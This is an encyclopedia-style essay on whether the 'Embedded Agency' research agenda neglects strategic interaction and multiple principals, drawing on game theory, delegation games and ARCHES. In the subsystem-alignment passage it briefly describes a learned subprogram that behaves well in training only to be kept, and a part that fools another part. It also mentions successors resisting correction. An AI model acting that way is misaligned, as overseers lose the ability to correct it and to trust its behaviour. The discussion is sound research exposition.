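# Multi-agent and multi-principal interaction in the embedded agency research agenda

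## Embedded agency and the question of other agents

Embedded agency is a topic in the theory of artificial intelligence concerning agents that are part of the world they act on, as a robot is part of the building it moves through. Most formal theories of rational choice assume a decision-maker that stands outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (2018), which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects the difficulties that arise without that assumption. It is mostly a list of open problems, with few results. A paper version followed early the next year (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), and the two substantially revised every version in August 2020.

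Critics of this kind of research complain that it studies only one agent at a time, while the AI systems people build will have to deal with one another on behalf of people who want different things. Readers need some knowledge of the list, a little game theory and the idea of delegation to judge this complaint.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

In *Embedded Agents*, the first post of the series, Demski and Garrabrant introduce two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do with a given input. Because he is not part of the game, he does not need to think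 about himself and can treat his own mind as indivisible and unchanging.

Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, written as a program, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). A program ten bits shorter than another thus starts with about a thousand times its weight. AIXI discards programs that would have produced a different history from the one it has seen. It then considers the possible continuations up to some final step and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

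Under some assumptions, this procedure does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic", meaning that they are made of different, more powerful stuff than their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

Emmy, the embedded agent, is part of the real world, so she does not interact with her environment as a function that takes her actions as inputs. Her action is itself a fact about the environment, and since she takes only one, it is unclear what she is comparing when she "chooses" the best. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She can change herself, perhaps for the worse. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her,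 which means that some of those parts could work against her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these complications overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, which would leave no clear boundary where the agent's output enters the world.

### The four groups of problems

Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties into four groups, which they regard as aspects of a single problem.

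"Embedded Agency" treats decision theory as the problem of choosing without a function from actions to outcomes. An agent that knows its own source code may be able to prove which action it will take, and must then ask what would happen if it did something it provably won't do. In one example, an agent that reasons by formal proof takes a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar bill because it has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. That statement is true only because the agent never takes the ten.

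Embedded world-models are representations of a world too big to fit inside the agent. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a set of hypotheses that includes the truth and discards the others as evidence comes in. Emmy's set does not include the truth, so many of the usual guarantees no longer hold. This group of problems also includes logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from one's existing beliefs.

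Robust delegation is about an agent that builds, or grows into, a more capable successor and wants the successor to keep serving its goals. The initial agent decides what to build but has to trust a successor it cannot predict in detail. The successor has to learn the goals of an agent that is slower, inconsistent and easy to manipulate, and it should accept corrections even when it has an incentive to resist them.

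Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent unified, with no parts that work against the whole or each other. An agent whose goal is to save the world may create a subsystem whose only goal is to make money, and that subsystem may propose plans that make money but wreck the world. Such subsystems can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich space of programs finds one with its own goal.

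### Games and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the standard mathematics for agents whose outcomes depend on each other's choices. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Strategies may be random. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

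An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the row player one more in either case, and the same holds for the column player, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is therefore not Pareto optimal, meaning that another outcome would make at least one player better off without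 making the other worse off. Games with this conflict between individual and common gain, for any number of players, are called social dilemmas.

The payoffs in the dilemma represent everything a player cares about, including other people, so a decent agent would not necessarily cooperate. An agent that put enough weight on the other player's payoff would have different payoffs, and so would be playing a different game. Sourbut and colleagues note that one can treat the means of cooperation in the same way. If the players could act on a signal that both observe, one can write that ability into the rules, which also creates a new game. The dilemma therefore arises only for players who have these payoffs and no such means of cooperating.

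### Principals and delegation

A principal is a person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the relationship as delegation, in which people want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They classify cases by how many humans and how many AI systems are involved. They use the term "stakeholder" and count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person. This would presumably exclude a company whose directors are suing each other, but Critch and Krueger consider it an open research question when an institution meets the condition.

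With one principal and one system, the question is whether the system does what the principal wants. Sourbut and colleagues call this the problem of control and split it in two, since a system can fail its principal by having different preferences or by being bad at pursuing the right ones. Two systems with two principals raise a further problem, which Sourbut and colleagues call cooperation.

Their example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the autobahn, worth 6 points, or a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion costs each of them up to 3 points. If a car takes the autobahn when its passenger would prefer the beach road, that is a failure of control. But suppose each car has exactly its passenger's preferences. A shared autobahn is still worth at least 3, more than an empty beach road, so both cars take it and sit in traffic. Neither car has failed to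 do what its passenger wants, yet each could have expected 4 points if they had tossed a coin for the autobahn.

If each player in the payoff table is an AI system with exactly the payoffs of its own principal, both systems defect and both principals get 1. Neither principal can fault their own system, because they would have got 0 if it alone had cooperated. If both systems instead work for one person who cares about the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 4, cooperation by only one system is worth 3, and mutual defection is worth 2. Each system then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears even though there are still two systems.

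The second principal makes the difference in this case. A second machine can cause problems by itself, because systems with the same goal may still choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this miscoordination and reserve the word "conflict" for failures between agents with different goals. They state that aligning each AI agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

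Sourbut and colleagues measure the loss in equilibrium by taking the gap between the best average payoff the players could reach and the average they get in equilibrium, then dividing it by the full range of payoffs, from everyone's worst outcome to everyone's best. For the table above, the loss is (2 − 1)/(3 − 0), or one third. They prove that for two players with two actions each, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1, even when each system shares its principal's preferences perfectly and always plays a best response. For example, if the lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 2.01 and the payoff for mutual defection falls from 1 to 0.01, defection is still the only equilibrium, and the loss is 1.99/2.01, or about 99 per cent.

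Sourbut and colleagues show that if each system shares its principal's preferences and the systems cooperate as well as they possibly can, the outcome is Pareto optimal for the principals. That outcome may not have the highest total welfare, because the systems may weigh the two principals' interests differently than an outside judge would. Someone therefore has to decide how much each person counts, a question that doesn't arise with a single principal.

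### Three claims in one charge

The complaint that the field neglects other agents comes partly from inside it. Andrew Critch co-authored a paper on logical uncertainty that Demski and Garrabrant draw on. In November 2020, he sorted areas of AI research by the simplest arrangement of humans and AI systems to which each applies. He put agent foundations, which studies basic definitions and theorems about agency and includes the problem list, under no humans and one AI system. He also argued that progress on aligning one system with one person is not enough for existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or something comparably bad.

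That label describes only the area's simplest application, which is to a lone agent. The area can still produce results that hold for many agents, and Critch names game theory among the subjects that agent foundations often includes. Hammond and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers have underrated and understudied the risks from many interacting agents, partly because making even one advanced system safe is an unsolved problem.

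Applied to the problem list, the charge contains at least three claims, and someone could accept one of them and reject the others.

The claim about the text is that the list has no entry for strategic interaction among agents with different goals, and none for multiple principals. The only way to check this is to read the text, including the August 2020 revisions. The reader has to decide beforehand what counts as an entry, since a passing example is less than an open problem with its own discussion. Either part of the claim could be true without the other.

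The logical claim is that solving the listed problems would not solve the missing ones. This doesn't follow from the textual claim, since a list of open problems in mechanics may leave out bridges, and someone who solved everything on it might still know how to build one. The logical claim has to be settled by argument and proof. Refuting it would take a derivation, from a theory of embedded agents, that such agents handle each other well. To support it, one needs a case in which every agent meets the standard set by the list and the outcome is still bad. The result about near-total losses has roughly that form, but it concerns ordinary game-theoretic players, who choose from a fixed set of strategies. Embedded agents might be able to read one another's source code or recognise copies of themselves, so applying the result to them needs a separate argument. Nobody has yet solved the listed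 problems either, so there is no solution from which to derive anything.

The practical claim is that the gap makes AI less safe or sends research in the wrong direction. Relevant evidence includes experiments with AI systems, observations of deployed ones, and the record of what researchers went on to study. The list's purpose also matters. Demski and Garrabrant say that they treat their problems as an "intellectual puzzle" and not as an "instrumental strategy", and that in most cases they are not trying to connect a particular problem to a particular AI failure. An omission from their list is therefore not necessarily a gap in a safety plan. However, they name risk from AI as one of the main reasons for recent work on such questions, and they hope the work will help future developers understand their systems. The answer may also change over time, since Hammond and colleagues still described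 groups of advanced AI agents as relatively rare in early 2025. The omission also does little harm if other researchers have taken up the missing problems.

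## What the problem list says about other agents

Other agents appear in all four groups of problems in "Embedded Agency", so the presence of one doesn't settle the textual claim. To count as an entry on strategic interaction, a problem must be one that Demski and Garrabrant name as open and also discuss, and its difficulty must come from another agent choosing a strategy to serve its own goals. An entry on multiple principals would need at least two people who want different things from one AI system, or from systems that affect each other.

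### Copies and predictors

A world much bigger than Emmy may contain a second robot with her source code and her experiences. If the two play a prisoner's dilemma, it is called a twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary players would both defect, but twins that run the same code on the same inputs will make the same move, so they either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy should act as if her decision steered both robots, and observe that the answer depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

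Demski and Garrabrant also mention Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes seems to gain you a thousand dollars either way, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. Demski and Garrabrant call a problem "Newcomblike" when some other part of the environment behaves like you, either because it is a similar agent or because it contains a good model of you.

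"Embedded Agency" considers the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control drops off sharply as the resemblance fades. It asks how that would work but leaves the question open. The answer can determine whether an agent should cooperate. Suppose the other player mirrors your move with probability c and otherwise moves independently. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating raises your payoff by 1 if the other player is a mirror and lowers it by 1 if it isn't, so cooperating is better only if c is above one half. "Embedded Agency" gives no way to determine c for an agent that someone else built for a different purpose, which is the usual case in strategic interaction.

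Another example does involve two parties with different interests. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The agent uses epsilon-exploration, which means it learns about its options by forcing itself to take each one occasionally and unpredictably. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants a guard who would never steal. A single unpredictable theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. Exploration therefore teaches the agent the wrong lesson, since the interviewer would not hire an agent with a settled habit of stealing. This is a good objection to a learning method, but the interviewer does little more than apply a fixed test, and the agent never has to work out how the interviewer will respond.

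A predictor can also influence an agent by telling it what it is predicted to do. If you always do the opposite of what you hear, no accurate predictor can tell you its prediction. If you would act as predicted on hearing either of two predictions, the predictor can choose your action by choosing which one to tell you. Demski and Garrabrant add that you pick your own pattern of responses, so you can pick one that benefits you. Extortion has a similar structure, since a threat is useful only against someone whose pattern of responses includes giving in. Demski and Garrabrant don't make that connection, and their predictor has no particular goal.

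### A card game with one decision-maker

The text's closest example of a proper two-player game uses a single card. Alice receives either a High or a Low card, with equal probability, and may show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants p to be small. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

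Under these losses, Bob does best by stating his true belief. If he thinks the card is High with probability q, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p = q.

Suppose they play once and Alice sees a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she is someone who shows Low cards, he will conclude that a hidden card is High and say 1. A policy of showing Low cards therefore costs her a dollar whenever her card is High, which is half the time, for an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob learns nothing and says one half, and she loses (1/2)², or 25 cents, every time. Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card. Once she is holding a Low card, though, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents.

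Alice has no better policy. The probabilities Bob states must average one half over many deals, however much she reveals, and the average of their squares is smallest when he always states the same probability. Showing half of her Low cards, for example, would cost her about 33 cents on average.

Demski and Garrabrant use the game to introduce observation counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had seen something else. Alice has to consider the world in which her card is High, although she can see that it is Low. Updateless decision theory gets this right by recommending whatever an agent's earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for money, and on heads it pays you a larger sum if it predicts that you would have paid on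 tails.

As that equivalence suggests, Bob is only a predictor. His payoffs only make him report what he believes, and replacing him with a machine that calculates the correct probability would leave Alice's problem unchanged. The difference between 25 and 50 cents comes entirely from her ability to commit, so the two-player game reduces to one player's choice of policy.

### Three bullets without a discussion

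Demski and Garrabrant list several problems near the start of their discussion of decision theory, including "reasoning about other agents more broadly", "extortion problems" and "coordination problems". These three bullets are the best evidence against the claim that strategic interaction is missing. The first covers more than copies and predictors, and extortion makes little sense unless the two parties want different things. But they don't discuss extortion or coordination in the body of the paper. A later passage on game theory does relate to the first bullet, since it concerns how agents can form beliefs about one another.

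The card game could have illustrated the undeveloped problems. Suppose Bob can commit as well, and he announces that he will say 1 whenever Alice hides her card. If she ignores the threat and hides everything, carrying it out loses him a dollar on every Low card. If she believes him, her best reply is to show her Low cards, and then he never loses anything. The table lists average losses, Alice's first.

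| | Bob states his true belief | Bob says 1 to every hidden card |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice never shows a card** | 25¢, 25¢ | $1, 50¢ |
| **Alice shows Low cards** | 50¢, 0¢ | 50¢, 0¢ |

This game of policies has two Nash equilibria. In one, Alice never shows a card and Bob is honest. In the other, Bob makes his threat and Alice shows her Low cards. Alice loses less in the first and Bob loses less in the second. If each commits to their own favourite before learning what the other has done, Alice loses a dollar and Bob 50 cents on average, which is the worst result in the table for both.

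Telling Alice to do what her earlier self would have committed to doesn't settle the matter, because Bob's earlier self could have been making the same calculation. Demski and Garrabrant instead discuss a different limitation, which is that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An agent smaller than its world cannot do that, so Alice has this problem even if there is no Bob.

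### Game theory as a problem about beliefs

The longest passage on game theory is in the discussion of self-reference under embedded world-models. An agent's map of the world is part of the world, so the map can change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road while the construction crew, who will see the map, intend to prove it wrong. The same problem can arise in rock-paper-scissors. If both players could predict each other better than chance, each would use the prediction to pick a winning move, and the predictions would turn out false.

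Game theorists avoid the paradox by having both players choose their moves at random. Demski and Garrabrant criticize this solution for telling the agents what the world looks like, when the aim was to understand agents that have to learn it. They also criticize it for dividing the world into agents and everything else and handling the agents "in a special way", which they consider "almost as bad as dualistic models of agency". Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) had already objected in *Reflective Oracles* that real players are no more fundamentally special than "rocks or clouds".

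Demski and Garrabrant want a theory in which other agents are ordinary parts of the environment and an agent learns about them as it learns about anything else. The obstacle is the grain of truth problem, which is to find a reasonable prior that gives positive probability to the other players' actual behaviour. *Embedded World-Models*, part of MIRI's web version of the text, lists this problem first among the open problems in its group, together with the general difficulty that the real world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Assuming that the truth is somewhere in the prior may be unrealistic for a single learner, but it is usually consistent, whereas with several learners the assumption can contradict itself because each is trying to predict something that depends on the others' predictions. If each tries to run the others' programs to see what they will do, they enter an infinite loop.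 Reflective oracles, which randomise their answers where a definite answer would produce a paradox, offer a very general solution but need agents with unlimited computing power.

This problem is named and has its own discussion, and it arises because there are other agents, so anyone who claims that the list ignores them has to explain why it doesn't count. The difficulty, though, is in forming correct beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant's example is rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss and there is only one equilibrium. The players therefore cannot both lose by failing to cooperate, and they cannot disagree about which equilibrium to play. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player could have perfectly accurate beliefs about the other and still defect.

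In a comment under the illustrated post *Embedded World-Models*, David Manheim argued that a strategy for playing a game must contain, at least implicitly, a model of the other player. An agent that models its opponent as a perfect Bayesian reasoner will probably play badly against the strategy the opponent actually uses. The model must also include the opponent's model of the agent and the opponent's uncertainty about how the agent looks for strategies. Manheim's comment is mostly about modelling, but he also pointed to his October 2018 preprint on failures among several optimising agents, with poker as an example.

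### Successors, adversaries and parts

One would expect to find principals under robust delegation. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the web text for that group, describes a "special type of principal/agent problem" in three forms. A human builds an AI system to help with the human's goals, an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves, or an AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself. Each form has one initial agent and one successor. In the second form, the two are the same agent at different times, but MIRI maintains that for an embedded agent this does not make the form deeply different from the others, because the agent's future self is just another part of the environment.

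The text uses royal succession and organisations that have to keep sight of their purpose as analogies, but only to illustrate how hard it is to preserve a given purpose over time. It leaves aside the fact that both involve many people who may want different things, as when brothers fight over a throne or founders quarrel over what their organisation is for.

Another example is a robot playing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with a toddler. In this formal game, the robot tries to help a human while working out what the human wants. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing any goal, or may seem to want almost anything if the questions are phrased the right way. Both problems make it hard to learn what the toddler wants. If there were a second toddler who wanted something different, a robot that understood both perfectly would still need some way to decide between them.

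The discussion of values has the same gap. Demski and Garrabrant list "we don't know what we want" as one of the main problems there, and their goal is a stable pointer to what we value, meaning a reference to human values that gives the AI system no incentive to tamper with them. They don't say who "we" are, which doesn't matter for the problem of tampering but does if two people disagree about what the pointer should point to.

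Adversaries appear in the discussion of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. In the adversarial form, agents make the measure worse by intelligently manipulating it. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that people who cite Goodhart most often mean this form, then ask what adversaries have to do with an agent that only wants to trust its future self or its helpers. They answer that a search through a rich enough space of possibilities is bound to find some that implement adversarial strategies. The adversary they go on to study is therefore a product of the agent's own search. They took their four forms of Goodhart's law from a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, one of whom was also working on the many-agent case in a separate paper.

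The same kind of adversary appears again in subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with one part that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to improve the world. They conclude that an agent should not depend on being able to outsmart its own parts. Such parts can also arise by accident. Someone searching for a program that makes pizza might get one whose goal is only to knead dough, and if that program is capable enough, it might behave well during training only so that the search keeps it.

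These are conflicts between agents with different goals, so subsystem alignment is arguably the closest of the four groups to strategic interaction. Demski and Garrabrant, however, wonder why anyone would build an agent whose parts fight each other, and they advise aiming for a unified system. They summarize subsystem alignment as building "*one* agent out of trustworthy *parts*". This makes sense for a designer who decides what all the parts are for. When two companies' AI systems negotiate a contract, no single designer sets the goals of both systems, and those goals differ because the companies' goals do.

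### Versions and references

MIRI posted its text on embedded world-models on 2 November 2018. A note on the illustrated version of *Embedded World-Models* dates 15 additional slides to 10 November. According to a comment below the post, the new material was on self-reference and the grain of truth problem, and MIRI had expanded its text to match. The passage on rock-paper-scissors and the complaint about game theory therefore appeared eight days after first publication, about three months before the first paper version of February 2019. These dates don't fit the idea that Demski and Garrabrant added the game theory in answer to critics, or that critics were attacking a text that did not yet contain it.

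The August 2020 revision came three months before Critch published his sorting of research areas. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists Newcomblike problems and reflective oracles among the new discussions. The revision gave Newcomblike problems, previously covered in a few sentences, their own section, and it added an explanation of what an oracle machine is to the existing passage on reflective oracles.

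Another change, by contrast, removed a mention of game theory. The earlier text suggested that an agent might know its own action in advance because it was reasoning about "a game-theoretic situation". The revised text says instead that a smart enough agent can deduce its behaviour from its source code. The revision also added the comparison with royal succession and human organisations, but no problem about several principals.

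The references show the same preference. Apart from reflective oracles, the game theory in them is mainly work on the grain of truth problem. Neither the paper's bibliography nor the reading list that Demski and Garrabrant keep on MIRI's website includes the work on program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. Both omit Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on the idea and the 2014 paper by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues on cooperation between such programs. Demski and Garrabrant must have known about this work, because they cite other work by five of Barasz's co-authors. They left out its theorems even though source code is a recurring subject in their problem list.

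### Why these problems

The textual claim is right about multiple principals if a topic must be a named problem with its own discussion to count as included, but it needs qualifying on strategic interaction. The grain of truth problem and Newcomblike problems have their own entries and involve other agents, but the first concerns what to believe about those agents, and the second concerns agents that resemble or predict the decision-maker. Extortion and coordination among agents with different goals get one bullet each.

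A closer reading of "Embedded Agency" won't show whether the problems it lists already include the multi-agent problems it leaves out. Fallenstein and colleagues offered reflective oracles as a foundation for game theory, but Demski and Garrabrant discussed them under world-models, so the heading a problem appears under is a poor guide to what its solution would provide. A theory of how far an agent's logical control extends might likewise help explain cooperation between strangers.

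The selection of problems also predates the four headings. Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as largely a reorganisation of the "Agent Foundations" agenda (2017), which Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote at MIRI. Their reading list includes earlier reports by Soares and Fallenstein on logical uncertainty and on trusting a future self whose actions one cannot predict. The reason for studying the problems is mainly what changed, from their value for aligning AI systems to their place in a "central mystery about how the universe works". Demski and Garrabrant say the lists overlap because both came from asking which aspects of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing.

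This is also their defence against the charge that they left something out. They worry that the basic concepts of agency are wrong, as shown by how poorly those concepts apply to embedded agents, and that developers who still rely on them will not understand what they are building. They are not trying to predict particular AI failures, and they compare their work to science and more applied alignment research to engineering. In their view, researchers who start from a list of safety requirements are more tempted to rely on shaky premises because they want an answer.

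The defence works fairly well for multiple principals. How to weigh the interests of two people who disagree is an old question in ethics and economics, and it would be just as hard for an agent that stood outside its world, so there is no special reason to include it in a list of puzzles about embeddedness. The defence works less well for extortion and coordination, because Demski and Garrabrant list both as problems in adapting decision theory to embedded agents. They evidently found both confusing for reasons related to embeddedness, but they never explain why they discuss copies and predictors and not extortion or coordination.

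## The argument for studying many humans and many AI systems

*ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), published less than two years after "Embedded Agency", sets out 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction from AI. Seventeen of them involve several people, several AI systems or both. Critch and Krueger compare their plan with a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, an early version of the agenda that Demski and Garrabrant later reorganised into the problem list. The first shortcoming they name in the 2014 agenda is that it does not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. They use definitions, historical analogies and imagined scenarios to argue for filling this gap, and Critch calls the result "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

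### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger try not to rely on the idea that AI systems have beliefs or desires, so they define successful delegation by three abilities people must have. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. In their analogy, a chief executive, Alice, delegates to an employee, Bob. Alice needs to know roughly what Bob can do and to explain what she wants in a way he will understand. If Bob starts behaving erratically, she also needs to be able to cancel his building pass or fire him.

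These problems become harder when other people are involved. If Alice wants to understand a competitor's system, the competitor may have good reasons to keep its workings private. An instruction that suits Alice may make her system interfere with everyone else. If a committee oversees one system, someone has to decide whether any one member can shut it down or all must agree. Letting any one member do it protects against a dangerous system, but it also lets each member threaten a shutdown to people who depend on the system.

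Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" to "alignment" because they find it unclear what alignment with several people would mean: that each system serves its own stakeholder, or that all the systems together serve everyone. They avoid this question by using human survival as their standard. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop or reverse the change. They call a prepotent technology misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment. People who disagree about nearly everything else can accept this standard, but it is a low one. A system that made one company's owners rich and left everyone else alive but destitute would meet it.

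The table counts the research directions for each kind of delegation.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | 12 | 8 |
| **Several human stakeholders** | 5 | 4 |

The counts understate the interest in groups because Critch and Krueger list each direction under the simplest kind of delegation it would help. For example, their category for one person and one system includes models from open-source game theory of equilibria among players who can inspect each other's workings. Even so, they found three times as many directions for the simplest kind of delegation as for the most complex, presumably because they had more existing work to build on.

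The problem list fits in the top row, because none of its four groups has an entry for several human stakeholders.

### From one system to many

Suppose someone works out how to make a powerful AI system do what one person wants. Outsiders will want some control over the system because it could affect them so much. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. They can make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that, for reasons like these, one person with one system will soon become many people with many systems.

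The thesis is about incentives, so it could fail if the first developer kept the system secret or stopped others from building one. Critch later admitted he might be wrong to expect such capabilities to spread widely. But if they do spread, engineers will have designed each system for one user without accounting for how the systems affect each other.

Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. They expect research on one person and one system to help researchers understand larger groups, and they call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society safely. But a breakthrough in that research could do harm if companies release it before anyone understands those larger groups. This claim about timing is compatible with the view that a good enough theory of single agents would eventually produce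 a theory of groups, since the theory of groups might come too late.

How dangerous the delay would be depends on how well people can coordinate without technical help. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a reason for optimism, because countries signed it just 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. For pessimists, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors' use of trading algorithms, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas. In a thought experiment set ten years from now, half of all people become able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

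Without deciding between the two views, they make the value judgement that it would be wise to think in technical detail about many people delegating to many systems before the world needs the solutions. Almost anyone could accept this, because it leaves open how many researchers should do the work and whether those researchers would do more good by working on alignment.

### Social contracts and human-compatible equilibria

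Two of the four research directions for many people and many AI systems are mainly about oversight and security. One involves finding the level of resources at which a research group could build prepotent AI, so that outsiders know when to inspect the group. The other involves trying to stop people from modifying their own systems in ways that endanger everyone else.

Social contract learning aims for AI systems to respect the terms, often unwritten, on which people and institutions deal with each other. In Critch and Krueger's example, Alice works for Alphacorp and Bob works for Betacorp. On a date, Alice knowingly offers Bob a chance to sell Betacorp's widgets to Alphacorp at an exorbitant price. Neither has read the relevant law, and Betacorp's shareholders would profit. Bob might still refuse because he thinks Alice should represent her employer properly. An AI system that cared only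 about Betacorp's profits would take the deal unless it expected to be caught.

Critch and Krueger suggest self-driving cars as a place to start. When two cars meet, each has to respect the other while protecting its own passenger well enough that the passenger keeps using it. Manufacturers also have to make sure that their cars don't collectively cause traffic jams. Cars could learn some of this by imitating human drivers, who communicate partly through how they move. But imitation alone won't prevent traffic jams, since human drivers cause them too.

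The other direction, human-compatible equilibria, concerns whether people can keep a place in an economy where machines could replace them. Critch and Krueger imagine that Alice writes a blog to attract clients to her small business. Her competitors hire companies that specialise in search rankings, so she hires one to design her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the company choose her headlines. She makes every decision herself, but eventually the company writes the whole blog.

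A more exact version of the idea uses program equilibrium, in which neither player would want to replace their own program after seeing the other's. Let H be a human, Q an AI system, and P a program that models the human's decisions. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in program equilibrium and P's play against Q is an excellent prediction of H's play against Q. The first condition means nobody could gain by replacing P with different software. The second allows the result to carry over from the model to the person.

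The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how a program might replace a person. Suppose Q cooperates only with players that it can verify will cooperate. It can read a program but not a human mind, so it defects against the human, who gets at most 1. A program that Q could verify would get 2, so an employer would gain a point by replacing the human with it. If Q had a good enough model of the human, it could cooperate with the human too, and no replacement could do better. But the human would also have to defect against programs that defect, because otherwise Q's owner could get 3 by replacing Q with one of them. Critch proved in 2019 that programs can reach this kind of conditional cooperation by reasoning about each other's code.

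People may also be too slow or make worse decisions. Critch and Krueger observe that a game could protect humans by checking whether a player is human and rewarding only those who are. It is harder to find roles in a real economy where people are irreplaceable for a less artificial reason. Critch and Krueger also warn that research on such equilibria could help AI systems deal reliably with one another while excluding people.

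### Scores for ten research areas

Five months after ARCHES, Critch (2020) gave ten existing research areas scores out of ten in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table's second column gives the simplest combination of humans and AI systems to which each area applies.

| Research area | Humans / AI systems | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
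|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | none / one | 1 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | none / one | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | none / several | 2 | 6 |
| Preference learning | one / one | 1 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimisation | one / one | 4 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | one / one | 6 | 7 |
| Interpretability | one / one | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | several / one | 6 | 5 |
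| Computational social choice | several / one | 7 | 7 |
| Accountability | several / several | 8 | 3 |

Agent foundations gets 3 for helpfulness, and computational social choice, which studies algorithms for making group decisions, gets 7. Critch attributes the lower score to how easily the work can be misused rather than to a neglect of groups, and the area's label names only its simplest application. He thinks theorems about agents are essential to AI safety, but a better understanding of human decisions could also help advertisers control public opinion. An arbitrary contribution to the area might therefore do no good, whereas one aimed at a real ethical problem could be extremely helpful. He gives agent foundations the highest educational value of the ten areas because he thinks it is the most useful for questioning faulty assumptions.

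Critch's helpfulness scores rise with the number of humans an area needs, averaging 2 for none, 4.75 for one, and 7 for several. They don't rise in the same way with the number of AI systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error while interacting, gets only 2, because Critch expects it mostly to help companies run fleets of fast machines that might endanger people. Interpretability, the study of how to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to humans, gets 8 even though it applies to one person and one system, because he hopes it will let institutions see enough of each other's AI to cooperate. His scores therefore support adding several principals to the problem list more than adding several agents.

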